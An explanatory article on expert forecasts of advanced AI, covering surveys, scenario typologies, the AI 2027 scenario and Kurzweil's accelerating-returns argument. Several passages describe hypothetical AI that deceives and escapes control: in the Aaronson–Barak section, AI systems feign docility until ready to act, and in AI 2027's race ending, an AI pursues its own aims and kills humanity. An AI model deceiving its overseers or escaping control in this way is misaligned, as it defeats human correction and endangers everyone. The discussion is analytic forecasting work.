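# Types of AI future, and whether experts' outlooks and jobs shape their forecasts

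## Scenarios, forecasts and expert outlooks

Researchers, economists, company executives and professional forecasters have made public predictions about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) for more than fifty years. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports 19 known surveys on when machines would reach human level, the earliest from 1972, and cites a count of around 1,300 public predictions as of 2018. The people making these predictions disagree about when such machines will arrive, whether their arrival will be good for humanity, and whether anyone will be able to direct what follows.

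Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, though definitions differ on the exact threshold. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the US policy research organisation RAND, uses the term for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level in many domains. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a stricter term from surveys of AI researchers, means machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A system that could do all office work but could not wire a house would count as AGI under several definitions, but not as HLMI.

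### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario is a coherent description of one possible future, with or without a probability. A forecast is a claim about what will happen or when, and it always has a probability, stated or implied.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, turned scenarios into forecasts by asking its members how likely each one was. Its organisers described several possible states of AI in 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, compresses years of research into days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cancer cures on its own. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant but does not transform much. *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the panel, reports that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% probability and the slow one 28%. A commenter objected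 that this summary misreports the answers, so the figures are better treated as an illustration than as evidence.

A writer can describe a catastrophe in detail while thinking it unlikely, so a scenario alone is a poor guide to what its author expects. Scenarios are more useful for preparing for several futures at once. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to treat even numerical forecasts of AGI the way defence planners treat a possible conflict over Taiwan, which they prepare for without first agreeing on how likely it is. Comparing experts requires their probabilities, because two people can both think a scenario worth preparing for and still differ tenfold on how likely it is.

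### Speed, value and control

Public discussion often confuses three questions about powerful AI, even though answering one does not settle the others. The questions are how soon it will come (speed), whether it will turn out good or bad for people (value), and whether people can steer it (control).

In spring 2026 the LEAP organisers asked experts, superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record) and members of the public when AI would manage software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, with 80% success. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median answers of 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. The organisers also asked about AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years, and 69.8% of superforecasters expected a positive effect, against 57.5% of experts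 and 42.0% of the public. The group that expected the fastest progress was therefore also the most hopeful. These group figures do not show whether the more hopeful individuals within each group also gave earlier dates, but they are some evidence against assuming that people who expect rapid progress see AI as dangerous.

Many AI researchers give some probability to both good and bad outcomes, so the beliefs of optimists and pessimists often overlap. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked machine learning researchers to divide probability among five long-run outcomes. The median probabilities were 20% for "extremely good", 27% for "on balance good", 16% for neutral, 10% for "on balance bad" and 2% for "extremely bad". (These do not add up to 100% because each is a separate median.) *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger survey from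 autumn 2023, in which 68.3% of researchers thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Of these net optimists, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction, and 59% of the net pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones.

Whether people control AI is also a separate question from whether the future is good. More than half of the researchers in the 2023 survey thought that authoritarian control of populations through AI deserved substantial or extreme concern. In that future, some people steer AI very effectively, and the result is bad for nearly everyone else. Survey questions can blur this distinction. In December 2024 AI Impacts, the research project behind the 2023 survey, asked researchers for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The mean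 answer was 18.3% and the median 10%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site. A respondent who expects people to hand power to machines and live well afterwards would struggle to know whether to count that future.

### How researchers collect expert opinion

Surveys reach the most people. AI Impacts has run four rounds of its Expert Survey on Progress in AI, with 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the 2024 results. The project invites people who have published at leading AI venues. For the 2024 round it wrote to 19,874 addresses and about 10% answered, according to Portfolio. The survey team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at these venues. Similarly,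 Zhang and colleagues found that respondents to the 2019 survey were more likely than non-respondents to work in academia, although they saw no worrying response bias overall. Grace and colleagues caution that expertise in AI research does not make their respondents experts in forecasting.

Panel surveys question the same people repeatedly, so researchers can distinguish changes of opinion from changes in the sample. In the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel, 264 experts and superforecasters answered twice over nine months about AI's likely level in 2040 on a ten-level scale of technological impact, where electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. The experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer. For the 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues also questioned 49 people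 from the 2016 round, whose combined forecast for HLMI had moved from 2062 to 2076. New respondents in 2019 gave a combined forecast of 2060, close to the 2058 from the 2016 survey. Because the panel was so small, its shift may be due to chance.

Interviews provide experts' reasons rather than numerical estimates. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from universities and leading AI companies. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

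In public statements, experts choose the question, the wording and the timing. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, an opinion essay in Time, puts the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. This is a forecast about value and has no date. Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, also appears in video interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research published with twelve current and former staff of AI companies. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on the series, relays Palisade's admission that the sample is unrepresentative: Palisade approached people through its contacts, those with something to say tended to accept, and members of safety teams are over-represented.

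*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) includes a comparison group of 1,321 AI researchers who estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI. Their median estimate was 5%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. The mean was higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very high estimates. An individual estimate of 50% is therefore far above the typical answer but still within that range. The answers vary too much for any single figure to represent the group.

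### How wording changes the answer

The 2023 survey contains the best-known example of how much a forecast can depend on the question. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a milestone called high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). They asked others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, which they called "full automation of labor". On most views, an occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close. However, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation of labor by 2116.

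Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the 69-year gap between the two dates. They point out that only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about full automation of labour followed questions about particular jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson, AI researcher), and thinking through these examples may have made people more cautious. Some respondents may also have read "automation" as the actual replacement of workers, although the instructions for both questions were to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. Sarma and colleagues make the same mistake in their summary of the survey, which describes full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment.

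The form of the answer also affected the forecasts. Half of the researchers received fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and gave a probability for each. The other half received fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and gave a number of years for each. The forecast probability of HLMI reached 50% after 34 years, in about 2057, with fixed years, but after only 17 years, in about 2040, with fixed probabilities. Grace and colleagues do not know which form is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight. The 2019 survey had shown the same pattern.

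The published year is also calculated from respondents' answers. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The analysts fit a gamma distribution, a smooth rising curve, to the three points to estimate that person's probability that the milestone will have arrived by any given year. They then average all the respondents' curves and publish the year in which the average reaches 50%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement. Zhang and colleagues observe that a gamma curve always climbs towards 100%, so the method treats people who think human-level AI may never come as if they expect it very late.

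The definition affected forecasts less than one might expect. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked their new respondents about a much easier milestone, when machines could together do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The resulting date was 2060, two years later than the 2016 respondents had given for machines that do every task. Many people seem to answer from a general sense of how far off powerful AI is, and adjust it only loosely to the definition they are given.

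### How far apart forecasts are now

AI Impacts published the 2024 round of its survey in September 2026. According to Portfolio, the combined forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) had moved to 2042, and the forecast for the automation of all occupations to 2098. The 2016 round had put HLMI at 2061, so the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18 between the two rounds. The answers were collected in December 2024 and were 21 months old on publication, which is a long time in this field.

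The LEAP organisers asked their panel about AGI between April and May 2026. They defined it as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system must also cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. Panel members estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert said 80%. If this does happen, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

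Software forecasts are narrower and look less far ahead. The panel's eight-hour question is based on a benchmark from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The benchmark measures a model's ability by how long the tasks it can complete would take a human.

| Source | Respondents | Target | Year of even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio, on the AI Impacts survey | AI researchers, December 2024 | HLMI: every task, better and more cheaply | 2042 |
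| Portfolio, on the AI Impacts survey | AI researchers, December 2024 | All occupations automatable | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Experts, April–May 2026 | Panel majority agrees that AGI exists, if this happens before 2100 | 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Experts, April–May 2026 | Eight-hour software tasks at 80% success | 2030 |

These dates are for different targets, so they shouldn't be averaged. The harder target also has the earlier date. HLMI covers physical work and must be cheaper than people, while the panel's AGI covers only non-physical work and may cost five times as much as people, yet the researchers' date for HLMI is eight years earlier. Different respondents, methods and wordings must account for much of this discrepancy.

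The Forecasting Research Institute's dates, 2050 for a 50% probability and 2065 for 75%, assume that the panel will agree before 2100. The median expert gives a 20% chance that it will not, so the overall probability reaches 50% only when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.5 divided by 0.8). The unconditional date for a 50% probability would therefore fall between 2050 and 2065. This estimate is rough because it treats the medians of many people as the beliefs of one person.

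Other forecasts are much earlier. Sarma and colleagues, writing in early 2026, found that the central estimates for AGI from prediction markets and from models based on trends in computing power fell in the 2030s, and that some leaders of AI companies expected it within one to four years. In an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The poll was small, and it counted as AGI any system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person.

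### Outlooks and roles

An outlook is an expert's general expectation of AI's future. Optimists expect powerful AI to bring very large net benefits. Pragmatists expect it to matter greatly, remain governable and mainly extend what people can do. Pessimists expect severe harm or an escape from human control, though they may well agree with optimists on when powerful AI will arrive. Doubters do not expect AI, or at least its present methods, to reach human-level ability.

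Differing definitions explain part of the disagreement between experts, but Sarma and colleagues conclude that a substantial part remains when people share both definitions and information. An expert's role, meaning their profession and type of employer, such as a university, an AI company, a safety organisation or the press, may help explain the rest. In interviews by Field and colleagues, academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading AI companies. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, in the Palisade interviews that SMARTmania describes, herself invites viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her. But Sarma and colleagues also report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions, which role alone cannot explain. This raises the questions of what types of future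 experts describe and how far their jobs help to explain which one they favour.

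## How possible AI futures are sorted into types

Writers on AI sort both possible futures and the people who predict them into types. Percentages for types of future are probabilities, while percentages for types of people are shares of a population. If 47% of a country's adults are optimists, the chance of a good future could still be much higher or lower than 47%.

Four tests help to judge a typology. It should apply one criterion at a time, its types should not overlap, they should leave no gaps, and observable signs should show which type is coming true. A scheme whose only types are "fast" and "good" mixes two criteria, so a fast, good future belongs to both types and a slow, bad one belongs to neither. Observable signs matter because people cannot prepare for one future rather than another if the two look the same until the last moment.

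### Optimists, pessimists, pragmatists and doubters

The four outlooks come from *The Forthcoming Artificial Intelligence (AI) Revolution* (2017), by the forecasting scholar Makridakis. He asks what role people will have once machines can do practically all human tasks at least as well and much more cheaply, and sorts writers by their answers. He counts the inventor Ray Kurzweil among the optimists, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the philosopher Nick Bostrom among the pessimists, Sam Altman of OpenAI and the physicist Michio Kaku among the pragmatists, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus among the doubters.

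Makridakis formed these groups by reading prominent authors, not by drawing a sample, so his paper cannot show how large each group is. He nevertheless writes that the vast majority of views about AI's future are negative. In a survey in the same paper, however, 51 of 60 participants in a conference on AGI expected AGI to be a net positive for humanity. People who attend such a conference are probably more hopeful than most, but the well-known commentators he had in mind are not a representative sample either.

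The scheme uses three criteria at once: whether people expect a good or bad future (optimists and pessimists), whether they think AI can be controlled (pragmatists), and whether they think it is feasible (doubters). The types therefore overlap. Someone who thinks that regulation will keep AI safe, and that safe AI will then bring abundance, is both a pragmatist and an optimist. The scheme also has no clear place for someone who expects to lose control and live well. Makridakis concedes that a world in which people let machines decide everything "may not be a bad world", yet he lists it under the pessimists.

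Makridakis's four types are groups of people, but he presents them under the heading "The Four AI Scenarios". A later version, Makridakis (2018), in *Forecasting the Impact of Artificial Intelligence (AI), Part 2 of 4*, again refers to four scenarios in its subtitle, while its abstract divides predictors into four categories. In Foresight's *Artificial Intelligence Guidebook* (2019), the editors also call the groups "four scenarios of possibility".

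The four groups do not correspond to four futures. An optimist and a pragmatist may expect the same future and disagree only about how much work it will take to reach it. Doubters predict a future without human-level AI, but that future could be rich or poor, free or oppressive.

### Webb's three scenarios and the two meanings of "pragmatic"

In *The Big Nine*, the American futurist Webb (2019) describes an optimistic, a pragmatic and a catastrophic scenario for the 50 years after the book appeared. The title refers to nine companies that she believes control the direction of AI: Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Facebook, IBM and Apple in the United States, and Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent in China.

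ProSPER, a group at Washington University in St. Louis, read the book in its book club in 2022 and summarises all three scenarios. In the optimistic scenario, the United States adopts a national AI strategy and forms an international alliance, and the alliance later limits how fast AI can improve itself. In the pragmatic scenario, the American companies put speed before safety, compete for government money and build incompatible systems. China exploits their poor security to hack Western devices and digitally conquers the United States. In the catastrophic scenario, the American companies create a digital caste system, and China eventually builds an AI that exterminates the population of the United States and its allies.

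"Pragmatic" therefore means nearly opposite things in the two schemes. Makridakis uses it for people who think AI is controllable and who want regulation and research to keep it so. Webb uses it for a future of half-measures, in which nobody takes control of AI's development and the United States suffers as a result. Makridakis's pragmatists would see Webb's pragmatic scenario as the result of governments ignoring their advice. Anyone who counted "pragmatic" forecasts across both works would be grouping people who expect AI to be kept under control with a scenario in which that fails to happen.

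ProSPER objected that the three scenarios amount to a cold war between the United States and China, and that Webb is too forgiving of the American companies. As the group summarises them, the scenarios seem to rank futures mainly by how well things go for the United States. They also vary many things at once, including government strategy, competition between companies, Chinese power and the climate, so a reader cannot tell which of these accounts for the different outcomes. None of the three covers a future in which AI progress stalls, or one in which both countries prosper under different political systems.

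### Five worlds in a flowchart

*Five Worlds of AI* (2023), by Aaronson and Barak, comes closer to passing the tests. Both are theoretical computer scientists, and they based their scheme on Russell Impagliazzo's 1995 paper, which named five possible worlds according to how certain open problems in mathematics turn out. The first question in their flowchart is whether AI progress will stall. If it does, the result is AI-Fizzle, where AI disappoints people roughly as nuclear power did.

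If AI progress does not stall, the scenarios divide by whether civilisation recognisably continues. If it does, the outcome can be good or bad. In Futurama, AI brings a change as large as the industrial revolution, but remains a tool and does mostly good. In AI-Dystopia, similar technology strengthens surveillance, destroys jobs and enriches a tiny elite. If civilisation does not recognisably continue, AI has become something like an alien species. In Singularia, it treats people as benevolent gods would, and in Paperclipalypse, it wipes them out, from hostility or indifference.

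Each branch of the flowchart applies one criterion with two possible answers, which leaves no gaps. But people disagree about what is good. Aaronson and Barak admit that some people could call a future Futurama while others called it AI-Dystopia, just as people now disagree about whether industrial civilisation has been a success. Impagliazzo avoided this problem because each of his worlds matched a mathematical conjecture, and the conjectures were mutually exclusive. Aaronson and Barak also allow for mixtures, for futures outside the five and for moves from one world to another.

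The descriptions of the worlds are also narrower than the branches that lead to them. In the comments on the post, the physicist John Preskill asked which world contains a humanity of cyborgs. Aaronson replied that it was probably part of Singularia, AI-Dystopia or Futurama, depending on whether one regards life as a cyborg as heaven, hell or neither. A reader on LessWrong, commenting on *Five Worlds of AI by Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak*, objected more generally that each category contains many possible worlds that share only an outcome. Aaronson and Barak illustrate each category with a single typical world, and the reader argued that the categories look more distinct than they are because the two chose typical worlds that are far apart.

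The scheme's main weakness is that observable signs may not show which world we are in. In Paperclipalypse, AI systems may pretend to be docile tools, like those in Futurama, until they are ready to act. Futurama, one of the better worlds, and Paperclipalypse, the worst, could then look identical for years. Aaronson and Barak conclude that it may make sense to concentrate on the other worlds even if Paperclipalypse is likely, because ordinary regulation could at best delay it.

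They gave no probabilities, but users of the forecasting platform Metaculus did, in *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024). By August 2025, 245 forecasters had given 29.9% to Futurama, 26.3% to AI-Dystopia and 18.3% to Singularia. The question closes at the end of 2049. The near tie between Futurama and AI-Dystopia is hard to interpret, because someone will have to decide in 2050 whether a mixed world counts as good.

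### Types based on speed

Sorting by speed alone avoids disputes about what is good. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, describes four trajectories for AI up to 2030, in which technical progress stalls, slows, continues at its recent rate or accelerates. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert assessment that many governments support, draws on these trajectories. The four trajectories differ only in speed and, in principle, have no overlaps or gaps. But an observer would need an agreed measure of progress to tell slowing from continuing, and progress could accelerate in software while it stalls in robotics. The trajectories also leave out value and control, so continued progress is compatible with both Futurama and AI-Dystopia.

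The RAND review by Sarma and colleagues sorts people into three archetypes by how they think AI will develop. Scaling maximalists expect larger versions of current systems, with AI's help in research, to produce AGI as soon as the late 2020s or early 2030s. Paradigm shift advocates think AGI also needs new ideas, and their forecasts range from the 2030s to the 2050s or later. Economic sceptics may accept an early date for AGI but expect it to change the economy slowly, in the 2040s or later.

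Sarma and colleagues point out that economic scepticism concerns a different question from the other two positions, so one person can be both a scaling maximalist and an economic sceptic. In their summary table, they also split the paradigm shift advocates into two groups, making four positions. They trace these positions to three disputes: whether current methods are enough, how fast AI will spread through the economy, and how fast it will improve after reaching human level. They describe two answers to each of the first two questions and three to the last, which gives twelve possible combinations. Some positions leave a question open and so cover several combinations, but the four together don't cover all twelve. For example, none of them fits someone who thinks that current methods are enough, that businesses will adopt AGI quickly and that progress will then hit lasting bottlenecks.

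A person's forecast date alone is not enough to identify their archetype. In 2024 the computer scientist Yann LeCun wrote that human-level AI "will take several years if not a decade", and added that it could take much longer. The early part of that range overlaps with the scaling maximalists' dates, but Sarma and colleagues class him as a paradigm shift advocate because he thinks large language models cannot reach human level.

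These archetypes come with observable signs. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching whether new models can handle unfamiliar kinds of problems, and they advise planners who assume AGI is distant to reconsider if AI automates more than half of AI research. They call the archetypes ideal types that individuals may combine, and did not derive them from survey data. Large language models did the primary drafting of the review, and human researchers directed, checked and revised it.

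### Probabilities for four AGI futures

A language model also had a large part in the best-known attempt to put probabilities on types that resemble the four outlooks. Makridakis and Michailidis (2025), in *The Forthcoming AGI Revolution*, a preprint without peer review, describe four futures:

- **Utopian Synergy:** AGI extends human abilities, and people share the benefits widely.
- **Regulated Progress:** international oversight keeps AGI safe and transparent.
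- **AGI Dominance:** superintelligent AI outpaces human control.
- **Developmental Stagnation:** technical or social barriers halt progress, and only narrow AI, built for specific tasks, remains.

The preprint gives Utopian Synergy and Regulated Progress a combined probability of 70%, AGI Dominance 20% and Developmental Stagnation 10%. It offers a short reason for each figure but no survey, model or calculation. The 70% is based on safety research, laws such as the European Union's AI Act and open-source projects, the 20% on competitive pressure, and the 10% on worldwide incentives to innovate. A summary table rates the probability of each favourable future as "high", dominance as "moderate" and stagnation as "low". The percentages may be little more than these ratings expressed as numbers.

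In an appendix, the two scholars describe how they worked with Grok 3, a model from the company xAI. They chose the title and gave Grok an outline and Makridakis's earlier papers. Grok expanded the outline and, after they approved it, wrote a 2,000-word draft with references. They then added newer material and sources until the text had grown to just under 7,000 words. The whole process took about a month. They report that Grok often invented convincing references, and that they often used its text as the basis for paragraphs, which they then edited. The appendix does not record who chose the percentages, which could be the scholars' considered judgement or numbers that Grok produced and they left in place.

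Even as informal judgements, the figures are hard to use. They have no date, and the 70% is not divided between the two favourable futures, which overlap because both include government subsidies to spread access to AGI. The 20% for AGI Dominance covers harms that would call for very different responses. Makridakis and Michailidis describe it as an existential threat, but their detailed example is a medical system that causes 10,000 wrong diagnoses a year in the United States and costs $1 billion.

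Metaculus forecasters gave a combined probability of 48.2% to Futurama and Singularia, the two clearly favourable worlds in their question. The comparison is rough because the preprint uses different futures, but it suggests that the preprint's 70% is somewhat optimistic.

### Levels that researchers chose

Researchers can define types of AI future themselves and then collect a lot of data about them. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, defined transformative AI as AI that replaces people in at least half of economically useful work. In summer 2018 they asked people at three AI conferences to forecast when each of five levels of it would arrive, and 164 people completed the survey. Each level specifies the share of people's paid tasks that AI can do, and whether this takes many specialised systems together (narrow) or a single system (broad).

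| Level | Combined forecast: years from 2018 to even odds |
|---|---|
| Narrow systems, 50% of tasks | 12 |
| Narrow systems, 90% of tasks | 25 |
| One broad system, 90% of tasks | 33 |
| Narrow systems, 99% of tasks | 50 |
| One broad system, 99% of tasks | 56 |

The researchers set these levels, and the respondents supplied only the dates. The researchers included no level for a broad system that does half of all tasks, because they could not envisage one that would manage only half. The levels overlap by design, since a world that reaches 99% has already passed 90%. They are therefore milestones on one path rather than alternative futures.

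The number of doubters in a survey depends on the level of AI in the question. Gruetzemacher and colleagues treated any answer above 5,000 years as "never". Fifteen respondents gave such an answer for the two 99% levels, but only five did for narrow systems at 50%.

### Types derived from survey answers

Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025), in *When Will AI Transform Society?*, let the answers determine the types. In 2024 they invited a random sample of 4,046 adults in Sweden to take part in a survey, and 1,026 responded. They then used latent class analysis, a method that looks for groups of people who tend to give similar patterns of answers. The groups are latent, or hidden, because nobody asks the respondents which group they belong to. The method has five steps:

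1. **Choose the questions.** The Swedish analysis used five yes-or-no questions: whether AI would lead to a major increase in unemployment, a major deterioration of democracy, a major improvement in living standards, major medical breakthroughs, and superintelligent machines beyond human control. Five such questions allow 32 different patterns of answers.
2. **Assume a number of classes.** Each class has an unknown size and, for each question, an unknown probability that a member will say yes. *Will AI Take My Job?* (2025), a similar analysis of Latin American data, uses the standard name for these, item-response probabilities. The method also assumes that answers are independent within a class, so that belonging to a class is the only reason why certain answers go together.
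3. **Estimate the unknown numbers.** A computer starts with random guesses and works out how likely each person is to belong to each class. It uses the result to improve its guesses, and repeats this until the model stops fitting the data any better. The Swedish team ran each model from 20 different starting points, because a poor start can lead to a poor solution.
4. **Compare different numbers of classes.** Extra classes improve the fit even when they mean nothing, so analysts use measures that penalise complexity.
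5. **Name the classes.** The computer produces only sizes and probabilities. The researchers read these and decide what to call each group.

Fors Connolly and colleagues chose three classes. Each percentage in the table is the probability that a member of a given class expects a given outcome.

| Outcome | Optimists (46.7% of respondents) | Ambivalents (42.2%) | Sceptics (11.2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
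| Medical breakthroughs | 96% | 81% | 33% |
| Better living standards | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| Mass unemployment | 21% | 70% | 8% |
| Deterioration of democracy | 14% | 69% | 28% |
| Uncontrollable superintelligence | 11% | 65% | Low |

These figures are enough to estimate which class a respondent belongs to. For example, suppose a respondent expects both benefits and none of the three harms. For each class, one multiplies the probabilities of these five answers by each other and by the size of the class. The result is about 0.164 for the optimists, 0.003 for the ambivalents and zero for the sceptics, because no sceptic expects better living standards. The probability that the respondent is an optimist is therefore about 98% (0.164 divided by the total of 0.167).

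The method still leaves important choices to the researchers, including the number of classes and their names. Three classes scored best on one standard measure of fit, the Bayesian Information Criterion, and four scored best on another, the Akaike Information Criterion. Fors Connolly and colleagues chose three because that model was simpler and easier to interpret, and because the four-class model failed a separate test of fit. Most people in the class they called "ambivalents" expect mass unemployment, damage to democracy and uncontrollable superintelligence, and the only benefit most of them expect is medical. "Pessimists" would also have been a reasonable name, and it would have made the main finding sound quite different.

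The choice of questions matters even more. The survey also asked whether AI would ever do all types of jobs as well as humans, but the team left this question out of the class analysis because the outcome is neither clearly good nor clearly bad. Of those who answered it, 71.6% said this would never happen, yet the class of sceptics contains only 11.2% of respondents. The team notes that wording about jobs may have encouraged doubt, as it did in the surveys of AI researchers. The five remaining questions did not mention regulation or the use of AI to extend human abilities, so the analysis could not have found a class of pragmatists, however many there are in Sweden.

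The Latin American study *Will AI Take My Job?* sorts respondents into four classes by demographic characteristics, economic perceptions, political attitudes and trust in institutions, rather than by their views on AI. It then compares fear of AI across the classes. In 2023, the share of each class with the strongest level of fear ranged only from 15% to 17%. The classes are therefore of little use for understanding attitudes to AI, though they may be real groups.

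Some evidence suggests that the Swedish classes are more than an accident of the method, because they are related to facts that the analysis did not use. People with higher education had 2.56 times the odds of being optimists rather than sceptics, and people who rated their knowledge of AI highly had 2.78 times the odds. The large middle group is also consistent with research cited in *Conditional Values* (2026), which found that positive and negative attitudes to AI coexist in the same people and that many respondents are neither enthusiasts nor sceptics.

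*Conditional Values* also cites the political scientist Philip Converse, who argued in 1964 that the general public's opinions are less closely connected to one another than those of elites. If that holds for AI, experts might form more sharply separated classes than the Swedish public does. Only a similar analysis of experts' answers could show whether they do.

### AI 2027 as a test case

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is detailed enough to test all of these schemes. A fictional American company uses AI to automate its own research during 2027, and its staff then find signs that their most capable system has aims of its own. The scenario has two endings. In the race ending, the company and the US government carry on for fear of falling behind China, and AI eventually kills humanity. In the slowdown ending, they stop using the suspect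 system and build others they can monitor. They still reach superintelligence, which brings great prosperity, but a small committee controls the AI.

| Scheme | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Makridakis | What pessimists fear | Partly what optimists hope for, partly what pragmatists recommend |
| Webb | Catastrophic in outcome, but with a different cause | Starts like the pragmatic scenario, ends nearer the optimistic one |
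| Aaronson and Barak | Paperclipalypse | No exact match |
| OECD | Progress accelerates | Progress accelerates |
| Sarma and colleagues | Scaling maximalist | Scaling maximalist |
| Makridakis and Michailidis | AGI Dominance | Features of all three AGI futures |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | One broad system, 99% of tasks | One broad system, 99% of tasks |
| Fors Connolly and colleagues | A believer would be ambivalent | A believer would probably be ambivalent |

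The race ending of *AI 2027* fits easily into most of the schemes that consider outcomes. It fits Webb's only partly, because in her catastrophic scenario China builds the AI that kills people, whereas in the race ending the AI acts for itself.

The slowdown ending is much harder to classify. None of Aaronson and Barak's worlds has a few people in command of a superintelligence. The ending's superintelligence is far too powerful for Futurama, but it obeys people, unlike the benevolent gods of Singularia. Power is concentrated as in AI-Dystopia, but most people become much richer. The ending also combines features of three futures described by Makridakis and Michailidis, with the abundance of Utopian Synergy, the close oversight of Regulated Progress and the concentrated power of AGI Dominance.

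*AI 2027* has two endings. Everyone dies in one and most people prosper in the other, but schemes based on speed or ability put both in the same type. Sarma and colleagues call *AI 2027* the most detailed public statement of the scaling maximalist position. The fit is imperfect even on speed, because their summary table associates scaling maximalists with a compressed takeoff, meaning a short interval between human-level and far superhuman AI, but elsewhere they write that *AI 2027* may be consistent with a gradual takeoff.

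The Swedish classes apply only to people, so placing each ending means working out how someone who believed in it would answer the five questions. Someone who believed in the race ending would expect all three harms as well as medical breakthroughs. Whatever they answered about living standards, the published probabilities imply at least a 97% chance that they would be classed as ambivalent. The label is odd for someone who expects human extinction, but the analysis found no class of pessimists. Someone who believed in the slowdown ending might expect both benefits, along with mass unemployment and damage to democracy, but not uncontrollable superintelligence. They would have about a 71% chance of being classed as ambivalent and about a 29% chance of being classed as an optimist.

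Describing each ending by its speed, value and control is more accurate than giving it a single label. AI improves quickly in both. In the race ending, the outcome is as bad as possible and nobody controls the AI. In the slowdown ending, a few people control it, and whether that future is good depends largely on what one thinks of rule by a small committee. The endings share every event until the story divides, so an observer in early 2027 could measure how fast AI was improving but could not tell who would end up controlling it or how good the outcome would be.

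## The optimistic outlook

Many optimists argue that machines will soon do most of the thinking behind science and industry, and that people will live far better as a result. The best-known argument for the first claim predates today's AI systems and comes from Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor whom Makridakis puts first among the optimists.

### Kurzweil's argument from accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argues that people misjudge the future because they assume change will continue at its present pace. An exponential curve looks almost straight over a few years, so everyday experience seems to confirm this assumption.

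Kurzweil begins by conceding that any single technology follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, and then leveling off as the method runs out of potential. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, is one such curve. He expected it to end by 2019 at the latest, when the parts of a transistor would be only a few atoms wide.

When one method levels off, however, another takes over. Kurzweil plotted the computing speed that $1,000 would buy for 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The machines used five successive methods: mechanical calculation, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Together, the five S-curves formed one continuous exponential. The doubling time for speed per dollar also shrank, from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966 and one year by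 2001. Kurzweil expected three-dimensional circuits to come next.

He explains this succession by feedback, since engineers use today's computers to design better ones. In his simplest model, computing power is proportional to knowledge of how to build computers, and this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. Knowledge therefore grows in proportion to itself, which makes it exponential:

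dW/dt = kW, so W = W₀e^(kt)

Here W is knowledge, W₀ is its starting level, t is time and k is a constant. Spending on computing also grows exponentially, and adding it to the model makes the growth rate itself rise exponentially. (Kurzweil makes a mistake in the algebra and ends up with a slower curve than his own assumptions imply, but growth still accelerates.)

In the model, a given amount of computing always adds the same amount of knowledge. If each advance instead needs more computing in proportion to how much people already know, the two effects cancel out and knowledge grows only at a constant rate. Much of the dispute over whether AI can rapidly improve itself is about which assumption is closer to the truth.

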